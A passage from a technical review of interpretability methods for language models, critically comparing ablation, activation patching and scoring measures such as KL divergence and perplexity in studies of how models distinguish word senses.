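| Extra loss as a share of the intact score, weights set to zero | 21 points | 0.7 points |
| Extra loss as a share of the intact score, weights from step 1 | 33 points | 0.4 points |

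Ablating these heads lowers the small model's score by a fifth to a third, which is good evidence that they contribute. In Pythia-410M, the effect is about 30 times smaller and appears mainly in the first twelve layers. In layer 24, where the model's vectors matched human ratings best, Rivière and Trott found no difference between ablating the chosen heads and ablating the comparison heads.

They suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function, so others can supply the clue when one is missing. Their choice of heads may also have contributed. In Pythia-410M they took the six that attended to clues most consistently across all the altered sentences, and these may not be the heads that matter most for "marinated lamb". They also leave open whether any of the heads specialise in ambiguous words. The same heads might connect "marinated" to "pork", which has no second sense to rule out.

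### Where in the model the senses separate

Distances between vectors are a convenient measure of sense choice, but they can fail to match the model's predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the two measures layer by layer in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs with homonyms like "bank" and 86 to 94 with words like "mouse", whose newer sense grew out of the older one. Both kinds of word gave the same pattern.

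For each pair, they took the residual stream vectors at the ambiguous word in the two contexts and measured the cosine distance between them, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. They also converted the stream at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The cosine distance peaked in the middle layers and then shrank partway. For homonyms in GPT-2, it averaged 0.069 in early layers, 0.215 in middle layers and 0.167 in late layers. The KL divergence kept growing, from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45.

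Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction between senses survives in the late layers, but that cosine distance understates it. Any ablation scored by distance, including Rivière and Trott's, could therefore change the model's predictions without changing the late-layer distance.

The middle-layer peak may have little to do with word senses, though. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the distance in Llama between uses of a word that keeps the same sense when a sentence is reordered, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

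| Median distance in Llama-3.2-3B | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms, different senses | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered sentences, same sense | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

The distances for homonyms are much larger, as Scott and colleagues stress, but the control distances also rise and fall. The gap between the two is largest in the early layers and shrinks in later ones. Ait Hou and Hwa similarly found that activations were least alike in the middle layers for all four kinds of sentence pair they tested, including pairs of unrelated words.

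If Scott and colleagues didn't normalise the stream before multiplying it by the output matrix $W_U$, some of the growth in KL divergence comes from the stream's length. They describe the multiplication but don't mention the normalisation that the model itself applies first. The stream usually gets longer with depth, and without normalisation a vector twice as long doubles every gap between the scores, which makes the probabilities more extreme. The reported value of 16.45 is hard to believe of two ordinary predictions after the same word. Assuming natural logarithms, it means that the tokens predicted in one context are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other.

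They also zeroed the residual stream one layer at a time. In Llama, this reduced the distance between the two contexts in later layers by only about 4% to 14%, but it reduced the KL divergence between the predictions by 95% to 100%. No single layer matters much for telling the senses apart by the first measure, while nearly every layer is indispensable by the second. Zeroing the stream is drastic, however, and the predictions may have stopped differing because it broke the model.

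### What swapping activations can show

Activation patching disrupts the model less, because it replaces activations with others the model produced itself. Scott and colleagues took the stream at one layer from one sentence of a pair, inserted it into the model's run on the other sentence, and ran the remaining layers. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the activation. The table gives the results for homonyms, with ranges covering swaps in both directions.

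| Share of the top ten that matched | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

Scott and colleagues take the figures for late layers as causal evidence that these layers still carry the distinction between senses. Whether the figures support this depends on where they made the swap and where they read the prediction. They report making the swap at the ambiguous word but don't specify where they read the prediction.

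The paper's own example doesn't fit this procedure. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are the same up to "bank", so the activations at "bank" are also the same, and swapping them changes nothing at any layer. But this pair isn't in the paper's list of candidate sentences for the experiment. In most of the listed pairs, the clue comes before the word, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

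The figures for the late layers show that the swap and the reading must have happened at the same position. No attention heads follow the last layer, so a change made at "bank" after that layer could not reach a prediction read at the end of the sentence. A swap in the last few layers would have had little effect on that prediction, and the match would have been far below 95%.

But if the positions coincide, a late swap has to work. The model computes its prediction only from the final stream at that position, so replacing the stream replaces the prediction. This would happen with any two sentences, even ones without an ambiguous word. The 95% therefore follows from how the model is built and is not specific evidence about senses.

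The early figures are not evidence of much transfer either. Scott and colleagues accepted a pair only if fewer than 40% of the top predictions matched before any swap. If they used the top ten here too, up to three tokens could match without a swap. That could account for all of Qwen's 23% to 24% and most of GPT-2's 34%.

The depth at which the match rises indicates where context reaches "bank". When the experimenters swap the stream at "bank" in a middle layer, later heads can still bring in "steep" or "local" from the sentence that received the swap. If the prediction follows the inserted activation anyway, most of the relevant context had already reached "bank" by that layer. This is largely true of layers 4 to 8 in GPT-2. Qwen's middle group spans layers 15 to 48, so its average of 66% to 69% shows only roughly where this happens.

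Even this rise isn't specific to senses, because many of the pairs also change the word's part of speech, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". A swap between these sentences also carries over the grammar of a noun or a verb, which strongly affects the next token. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, which probably favoured such pairs. Swaps between two contexts with the same sense, such as "the local bank" and "the Swiss bank", would show how much of the rise comes from context in general.

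In Ait Hou and Hwa's counts, the share of sense-selective neurons is highest in GPT-2's layer 0 and roughly level after that. If the context reaches the word mostly by the middle layers, one would expect more of these neurons there than at the start. Layer 0 has its own attention heads, which could bring in information from a neighbouring word, but neurons that passed the threshold by chance would also give a flat profile.

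## How a group of neurons is removed

Unlike activation patching, ablation is meant to take information out of the model, so the values that overwrite the activations should reveal nothing about the text the model is reading. An experimenter goes through six steps:

1. Choose the group. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa formed four groups: neurons selective for sense A, neurons selective for sense B, sense-blind neurons and random neurons.
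2. Choose the positions and layers. They overwrote neurons only at the target word, but in all layers at once.
3. Run the intact model on a sentence and save its predictions.
4. Run the model on the same sentence again and overwrite the group's activations as the computation reaches each layer. Everything else works as usual, so later neurons and heads react to the altered stream and may partly make up for the loss (self-repair).
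5. Compare the two sets of predictions.
6. Do the same with control groups of equal size.

In GPT-2, each group contained 142 neurons. The percentages that Ait Hou and Hwa report for each layer add up to about 286 sense-selective neurons for a typical word, or 143 per sense if they are split evenly between two senses. The experiment therefore probably removed nearly all the neurons selective for a given sense, but only a small sample of the sense-blind ones. If 1,000 neurons per layer were sense-blind, as in the earlier illustration, 142 would be just over 1% of the total across all layers.

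An experimenter can easily overwrite the wrong values in step 4. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes such an error in existing code for ablating GPT-2's attention heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, but the block had already mixed its 12 heads together by that point, so the code removed part of every head's contribution. The resulting importance scores correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct procedure, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A similar mistake is possible with MLPs. The experimenter has to overwrite a neuron's activation before the model multiplies it by the neuron's vector $v_i$. Zeroing a coordinate of the MLP's output would instead remove part of what every neuron adds.

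### What to put in place of the activation

Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i(x)$ on text $x$, and the experimenter overwrites it with $a_i'$. If $S$ is the group of overwritten neurons in a layer, the stream at that position immediately changes by

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in S} \left(a_i' - a_i(x)\right) v_i$$

Four common methods differ only in the choice of $a_i'$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero-ablation:} \quad & a_i' = 0 \\
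\text{mean-ablation:} \quad & a_i' = \mu_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} a_i(x') \\
\text{resampling:} \quad & a_i' = a_i(x') \text{ for another text } x' \\
\text{negative scaling:} \quad & a_i' = -\lambda\, a_i(x), \quad \lambda > 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $D$ is the dataset used to compute the mean. The form detector from earlier, for example, averages 2.0 on "bank" and 0.5 on other words. Suppose its activation is 2.2 in a sentence about a loan and its vector $v_i$ has length 2.

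| Method | New activation | Change in activation | Distance the stream moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −2.2 | 4.4 |
| Mean-ablation, average over many words | 0.5 | −1.7 | 3.4 |
| Mean-ablation, average over "bank" sentences | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Resampling from a sentence about a violin | 0.3 | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| Resampling from a sentence about a riverbank | 1.7 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Negative scaling with $\lambda = 1$ | −2.2 | −4.4 | 8.8 |

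Negative scaling moves the residual stream furthest, but it doesn't remove the neuron's information. The new activation still depends on the text, and anyone who knew $\lambda$ could recover the original. Negative scaling shows what happens when a neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction, and experimenters have used it on proposed entity cells.

The fifth method, projecting out a subspace, applies to a whole vector of activations $a$. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is

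$$a' = a - UU^\top a$$

For example, suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and the experimenter projects out the direction in which both rise equally. The new activations are 1 and −1. Their average has gone to zero, while the difference between them is still 2. A projection can therefore remove a signal spread over thousands of neurons without silencing any of them, and Ait Hou and Hwa use one to remove what they call a lexical identity subspace. If the chosen directions are the axes of individual neurons, projection is the same as zero-ablation. One can also project around the mean,

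$$a' = \mu + (I - UU^\top)(a - \mu)$$

which becomes mean-ablation for the same choice of directions.

### What mean-ablation leaves in place

Zero is a simple replacement, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be neutral for the model, a point made in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). If a neuron's activation is usually near 3, later layers have learned to work with three times its vector in the stream, and zero-ablation takes that away too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, sets this out by splitting a component's output into its average and its departure from the average. For a neuron:

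$$a_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Zero-ablation removes both the average part of a neuron's activation and $\delta_i(x)$, whereas mean-ablation removes only $\delta_i(x)$. Leaving the average part in place seems reasonable because it is the same for every text and so carries no information about which text the model is processing.

But the average depends on the dataset. In the table above, replacing the neuron's activation with its average over many words moves the stream by 3.4, while using its average over "bank" sentences moves it by only 0.4. The second average is the neuron's usual response to "bank", so the neuron still signals "bank" almost as strongly as before. The ablation then removes only what distinguishes one "bank" sentence from another, and a small effect would be little evidence of whether the model needs the neuron to identify the word.

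Ait Hou and Hwa replace activations with the neurons' "dataset mean". This leaves open whether they averaged over all their words or only over the sentences for the word in question. If they averaged over one word's sentences, the groups would also differ by construction. With equally many sentences for each sense, a neuron's typical (root-mean-square) distance from its mean is

$$\sigma \sqrt{1 + d^2/4}$$

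where $\sigma$ is its spread within a sense and $d$ is its Sense Selectivity Index. At $d = 2$ the distance is $1.41\sigma$, and at $d = 0.5$ it is $1.03\sigma$. Relative to its own spread, the selective neuron moves further. In absolute terms the order could be reversed, since a high index can also come from a small $\sigma$. The experimenter would have to measure the distances to know.

A neuron's ordinary behaviour can also depend on position in the text, differing between the name `len` on the first line of a program and the same name twenty lines later. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, therefore calculated a separate average and spread for neurons in a code model at each kind of position. For the same reason, an average over every token in a corpus, including commas and articles, may be an unusual value for a neuron at a noun.

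Resampling makes it easier to see what information the ablation removes. Replacing a neuron's activation at "bank" in a sentence about a lender with its activation at "bank" in a sentence about a riverside removes its information about the word's sense but keeps its information about which word it is. To remove the word's identity and keep the context, an experimenter could use the activation from the same sentence with "bank" changed to "shop". Such closely matched sentences are hard to find in natural text, so the experimenter would probably have to write them.

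### How much the choice of method matters

In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared several ablation methods in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They expected ablation to do damage both by removing useful information and by adding noise when the replacement is far from the neuron's usual value. They proposed "peak ablation", which replaces the neuron's activation with its most common value. The table shows how often three language models still predicted the right token with a random half of their attention neurons ablated.

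| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resampling, three versions | 26–30% | 18–27% | 16–25% |

Replacing activations with zero, the mean or the peak gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, so the three values are nearly the same. Resampling did much more damage, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. Activations from ordinary sentences might have done less damage. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention neurons partly because MLP neurons tend to have positive activations and are harder to analyse. The three methods may therefore not agree as closely for the neurons in a test of word identity.

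Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make a similar distinction between two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the text. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false information, which may make the model treat the text as a different one or put it in a state it never encountered in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

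$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Gradient descent finds $a^*$, starting from the mean. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) later included this method.

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean-ablation. By this measure, about two-thirds of the damage from mean-ablating a typical component came from spoofing.

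Spoofing can explain why an ablation has a large effect, but not a null result. Since $a^*$ is the best constant and a random replacement is a mixture of constants, no replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average than $a^*$. If mean-ablation barely changes the predictions, optimal ablation on the same texts would do no more damage. However, optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of a narrow dataset. If every sentence contains "bank", the best constant for a "bank" neuron is probably close to its usual value for "bank", so the ablated neuron would still encode the word.

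More recent comparisons suggest that zero and mean ablation give similar results when the mean is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units in seven models by both methods and correlated the resulting drops in performance on grammar tests. The correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose mean activations are almost zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. Zero-ablating Ait Hou and Hwa's groups in GPT-2 could therefore well have given different results.

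*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that zero and mean ablation had similar effects in Llama. Ablating five selected heads lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) studied damage to a model's weights instead of its activations. Replacing weights with their overall mean, which was close to zero, had nearly the same effect as replacing them with zero.

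In other studies, the conclusion depended on the ablation method. In *TinySQL* (2025), which studies models that write database queries, zero-ablation selected sets of components that preserved performance much better than random sets did. Mean-ablation selected smaller sets that did about as well as random ones. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero-ablation because the versions of mean-ablation it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads' output as a whole, including its average.

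### Control groups of equal size

Removing a control group of the same size shows how much damage to expect from removing that many neurons of any kind. Ait Hou and Hwa matched their groups by the number of neurons in each layer. This avoids comparing early layers with late ones, but removing equal numbers of neurons can still change the residual stream by very different amounts.

The size of the disturbance $\Delta h$ depends on how far each activation moves, how long each neuron's vector is, and whether the vectors point the same way. If 142 neurons in one layer each moved the stream by 1 in perpendicular directions, the total would be $\sqrt{142} \approx 12$, compared with 142 if they all moved it in the same direction. Neurons that respond to the same word may well have more similar vectors than random neurons do.

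Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured how much of an ablation's effect comes from the size of the disturbance alone. They mean-ablated whole blocks in image classifiers. For each block, they calculated how the ablation changed the stream, shuffled the coordinates of that change, and applied the shuffled change to the intact model. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

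In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount (the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect the loss of specific content. A language model might behave like either classifier, and an experimenter who matched groups only by the number of neurons couldn't tell which.

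Experimenters can also match the controls by the size of the disturbance from the start. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) did this for sparse autoencoder features, adding random features to the control set until removing the set changed the residual stream by about as much as the real ablation. The same procedure would work for neurons. The controls may still differ from the ablated neurons in other ways, such as in the size of their activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studied a residual stream channel with an exceptionally large activation. The model seemed to correct changes to this channel more strongly than equally large changes to a random one, but the difference disappeared when the comparison channels also had large activations.

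A single random group is a weak control because random groups vary. The experiments in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) average over ten random sets of equal size. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 from the same layers as the heads under test. This took little compute because he had already ablated all 144 heads one at a time and only needed to average the results. An experimenter who ablates whole groups together has to run the model again for every draw.

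Huang also chose the heads on one half of the data and tested them on the other, so that chance features of the first half couldn't inflate the result. When the model had to copy a repeated word sequence, ablating a selected head reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws did as much damage as the selected heads. But the damage was not clearly specific to copying. Ablating the selected heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, but a test of whether this gap was larger than for random heads gave a $p$-value of 0.078, which rose to 0.274 in a larger repeat.

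Ablating parts one at a time, or in small samples, can also understate what they do together. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from a MambaVision model, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone. If sense-blind neurons can replace one another in a similar way, removing about 1% of them would show little about what the whole population does.

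### An early warning about null results

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that ablating neurons may reveal little about them, even when they can strongly affect the output. The "neurons" in their study were the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's representation of a word after a given layer, not MLP neurons. They ranked these coordinates by how much they varied with a grammatical attribute, such as gender in Spanish. One of their rankings used the difference between the average representations of masculine and feminine words.

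They then changed the 50 top-ranked coordinates after layer 2 in two ways. The first was zero-ablation. The second, which they call translation, moved the coordinates from the average for the word's actual gender towards the average for the other:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i \left(q_i(\text{other}) - q_i(\text{actual})\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the average value of coordinate $i$ for words of a given gender. The factor $\alpha_i$ is 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and falls towards 0 for lower-ranked coordinates.

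| Change to the 50 coordinates | Wrong word predicted | Right word with its gender changed |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Moved towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

Both columns are shares of all predictions. The last column counts outputs such as "roja" for "rojo", the feminine and masculine forms of "red". Most of the errors after translation were therefore of the intended kind, although from ablation alone these coordinates would have seemed almost unrelated to gender.

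The contrast is partly because Antverg and Belinkov didn't mask any words. The model only had to reproduce a word it could see, and the other 718 coordinates still contained plenty of information about it. In most of their tests, zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates after layer 2 didn't increase the error rate. Zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates first sometimes had more of the intended effect than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first.

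Zeroing and translation also change a coordinate by very different amounts. Suppose a coordinate averages 0.3 for masculine words and −0.3 for feminine ones. Setting it to zero, halfway between the two, removes its evidence about gender and leaves only the evidence in the other coordinates. Translation with a factor of 8 moves it from 0.3 to −4.5, fifteen times its average for feminine words. The coordinate then gives very strong evidence for the wrong gender, which can outweigh the evidence in the other coordinates.

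Some of the 49% may therefore come from how far the coordinates were moved. Antverg and Belinkov found that moving the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect on the output, but this doesn't control for the size of the move, because those coordinates differ least between the genders and the formula hardly moves them. The large share of gender changes is better evidence that the direction mattered, since a random disturbance of any size would be unlikely to turn so many words into their other-gender counterparts.

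Translation shows that the later layers *can* use these coordinates to determine gender, but the ablation suggests that they don't depend on them in normal use. Similarly, if ablating sense-blind neurons has little effect, the model can do without them, but they might still influence its predictions when active. An experimenter could test this by moving the form detectors for "bank" towards their usual values for "violin" and checking whether words like "bow" and "strings" become more likely. As a control, the experimenter could move random neurons so that they disturb the stream by the same amount.

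## KL divergence and the other measures taken after removal

An experimenter can score an ablation by checking a few chosen words, such as "loan" and "river", or by comparing the model's whole next-token distribution before and after. KL divergence compares whole distributions. If $p_i$ is the probability that the intact (clean) model gives to token $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability after the ablation, then

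$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the factor by which each token's probability fell, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the clean probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the model has just read "bank" in a text about lending, and only four tokens can come next. The table shows two ablations, each of which swaps the probabilities of two tokens.

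| | loan | river | the | of | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Sense swap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.041 |
| Grammar swap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |

In both the sense swap and the grammar swap, one token's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the KL is $0.3 \ln 1.5 - 0.2 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.041$ nats. But only the sense swap makes the model prefer "river" to "loan", while the grammar swap doesn't change how the model handles the two senses. KL measures how much the predictions changed, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the meaning.

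KL also depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the clean model gives "shore" a probability of 0.1% in a text about lending, and an ablation raises it to 10%, lowering all other tokens' probabilities proportionally. The KL from clean to ablated is 0.10, while the KL from ablated to clean is 0.37. The usual direction, from clean to ablated, gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely under the clean model, so it is less sensitive than the reverse when a very unlikely word that fits the wrong sense becomes much more likely.

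### How much change a small KL represents

Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations produced KL values of about 0.001 to 0.0001, which are hard to interpret without a conversion. The easiest is into changes in the logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If an ablation changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$, the definition of softmax gives

$$\ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = -\delta_i + \ln \sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}$$

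Averaging over tokens with the clean probabilities as weights turns the left side into the KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\delta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

The last step holds for small changes, because the logarithm of the average of $e^{\delta}$ is then close to the average of $\delta$ plus half the variance of $\delta$. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same approximation in matrix form, and *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) shows that the matrix expression equals this variance. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the variance.

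The rule works well even for the swaps in the table, where it gives 0.0403 and the exact value is 0.0405. A KL of 0.001 corresponds to a variance of 0.002, or a typical logit shift of about 0.045. A shift of that size would raise a token's probability from 20% to about 21%. The shift grows with the square root of the KL, so the three- to fivefold KL ratio that Ait Hou and Hwa report between sense-selective and other groups in their smaller models corresponds to shifts only about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large.

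The "typical" shift is weighted by probability, so a test of word senses can miss large relative changes in unlikely words. Suppose "loan" has a probability of 0.3% instead of 30%, "river" has 0.2%, and other tokens share the rest. Swapping the two now gives a KL of only 0.0004, well within the range of Ait Hou and Hwa's results, even though the model's preference between the senses has reversed. A small KL does limit the total probability that can have moved, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, or 2.2 percentage points for a KL of 0.001. If the words that reveal the sense have less than that between them, this limit doesn't rule out a reversal.

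Running the same model with less precise arithmetic can also produce a KL divergence of this size. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) gave 500 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and compared its predictions in several number formats with those in 32-bit precision.

| Change from 32-bit precision | Mean KL | Prompts where the top token changed |
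|---|---|---|
| 16-bit format FP16 | 0.00001 | 0.6% |
| 16-bit format BF16 | 0.0008 | 1.8% |
| BF16 with weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.010 | 4.4% |
| BF16 with a less precise attention routine | 0.067 | 7.4% |

KL divergence grows nearly 6,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the share of changed top tokens grows 12-fold. With the two 16-bit formats, the top token changed only on prompts where the two leading logits were less than 0.25 apart. Whether the top token changes depends heavily on how close the leading logits were before the model was altered.

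Rounding is unlikely to explain Ait Hou and Hwa's KL values, since they ran models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32-bit precision. Repeating the experiment in BF16 would require more care, because Wu and Xu found that processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone gave a mean KL of 0.0009 in that format. If the clean and ablated runs used different batch sizes, that difference alone could produce a KL about as large as Ait Hou and Hwa's.

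### When any change in prediction counts

KL is a good choice for testing whether a component affects the predictions at all. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates of the residual stream with unusually large values. In GPT-2's final layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for about 97% of the average cosine similarity between two random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel wanted to know whether these coordinates had a similar share of influence on the model's predictions.

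"All Bark and No Bite" (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For each coordinate, it averaged the KL divergence from the clean to the ablated output distribution over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. The paper chose KL over accuracy or perplexity because it was studying how much the predictions changed, rather than performance on a task. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity, which the paper calls rogue dimensions, hardly changed the predictions. Rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

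As in Scott and colleagues' experiments, cosine similarity and KL led to different conclusions about the same model. Ait Hou and Hwa's evidence that word identity dominates the overlap between activations rests mainly on cosine similarity, though between MLP activations rather than residual stream vectors. They got the same ordering when they compared only which neurons were active, a measure that a few large activations can't dominate. Even so, word identity's large share of the overlap is no reason to expect it to have a large influence on predictions.

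### Neurons that change confidence

Removing a component can also produce a substantial KL divergence without affecting the choice between words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in the last layer that mainly control the model's confidence. They are called entropy neurons, after the entropy of a distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

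An entropy neuron has a long output vector $v_i$ that points almost entirely in directions the output matrix $W_U$ maps nearly to zero. In GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream are like this. The vector has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the stream longer. The final normalisation then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and flattens the distribution. When Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six of these neurons with the normalisation scale held fixed, the effect on the loss was much smaller than when the scale could change, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. For 100 random neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference.

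In the four-token example, ablating an entropy neuron might multiply every gap between logits by about 2.5. The probabilities would become 0.366 each for "loan" and "the" and 0.134 each for "river" and "of", and the KL would again be 0.041. The order of the tokens would stay the same, and the model would favour the lender sense more strongly.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in LLaMA-2-7B that behave this way, with a clear effect on entropy and little effect on the top token. Later studies also found an effect on confidence. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of a model's answers to questions, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium had a disproportionately larger effect on entropy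 than on loss.

The effect on the top token isn't always negligible, however. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons shifted some predictions towards the prompt's version, with scores from 2% in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. In Phi-1.5, the overall number of shifts was in the top 1% of results from ablating 100 random groups of the same size. Changing a neuron that mostly regulates confidence can apparently still affect which of two competing answers the model predicts.

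### Change in perplexity

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the text that actually follows. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. The quantity in brackets is the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model does as well as if it were guessing uniformly among 50 tokens. An ablation that makes the real text less likely raises the perplexity.

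KL can't be negative, but a change in perplexity can. *DV-Lens* (2026) proves an identity that explains the difference. If the actual next token is $y$, then

$$\text{change in loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] - \delta_y$$

In the sense swap, the loss rises by 0.405 if the next token is "loan", falls by 0.405 if it is "river", and stays the same if it is "the" or "of". If these tokens occurred at the rates the clean model predicts, the average change would be $0.3 \times 0.405 - 0.2 \times 0.405 \approx 0.041$, which is the KL. Real text doesn't follow the model's probabilities exactly, so a sample may contain enough extra tokens like "river" that the ablated model has a lower loss on it than the clean one.

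The paper *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the change in loss to indicate how useful an attention head is, and KL divergence to indicate how much the head affects the output, whether it helps or hurts. Entropy neurons can do both. One of the strongest in GPT-2 slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. These effects partly cancel in an average, so Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss.

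Small effects are also harder to detect with perplexity. Li and Janson point out that KL needs far less data than the loss, because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while the loss uses only the probability of the token that came next. The small-change rule shows how large the difference is. If next tokens follow the clean model's probabilities, the change in loss has an average equal to the KL and a variance of about twice the KL. With $n$ independent predictions, the noise in the average is about $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}/n}$. For a KL of 0.001, it takes 2,000 predictions to reduce the noise to the size of the effect.

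A drawback of KL is that it treats the clean model as the standard. Li and Janson note that comparison with the clean model can substitute for comparison with real text only if the clean model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Otherwise, the two measures may lead to quite different conclusions. If GPT-2 processes "bank" in the wrong sense and an ablation corrects the error, KL rises even though the model now handles the word's meaning better.

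### Measures aimed at the sense

One can test whether the model still distinguishes two senses of a word by looking only at words that reveal the sense. Ait Hou and Hwa call these diagnostic tokens, and for "bank" they used two per sense, including "loan" and "river". Sense accuracy is based on these tokens' probabilities in held-out sentences. It is most naturally calculated as the share of sentences in which the tokens for the intended sense are more likely than those for the other. In the lending text above, the sense swap turns a correct answer into a wrong one, while the grammar swap and the change in confidence have no effect.

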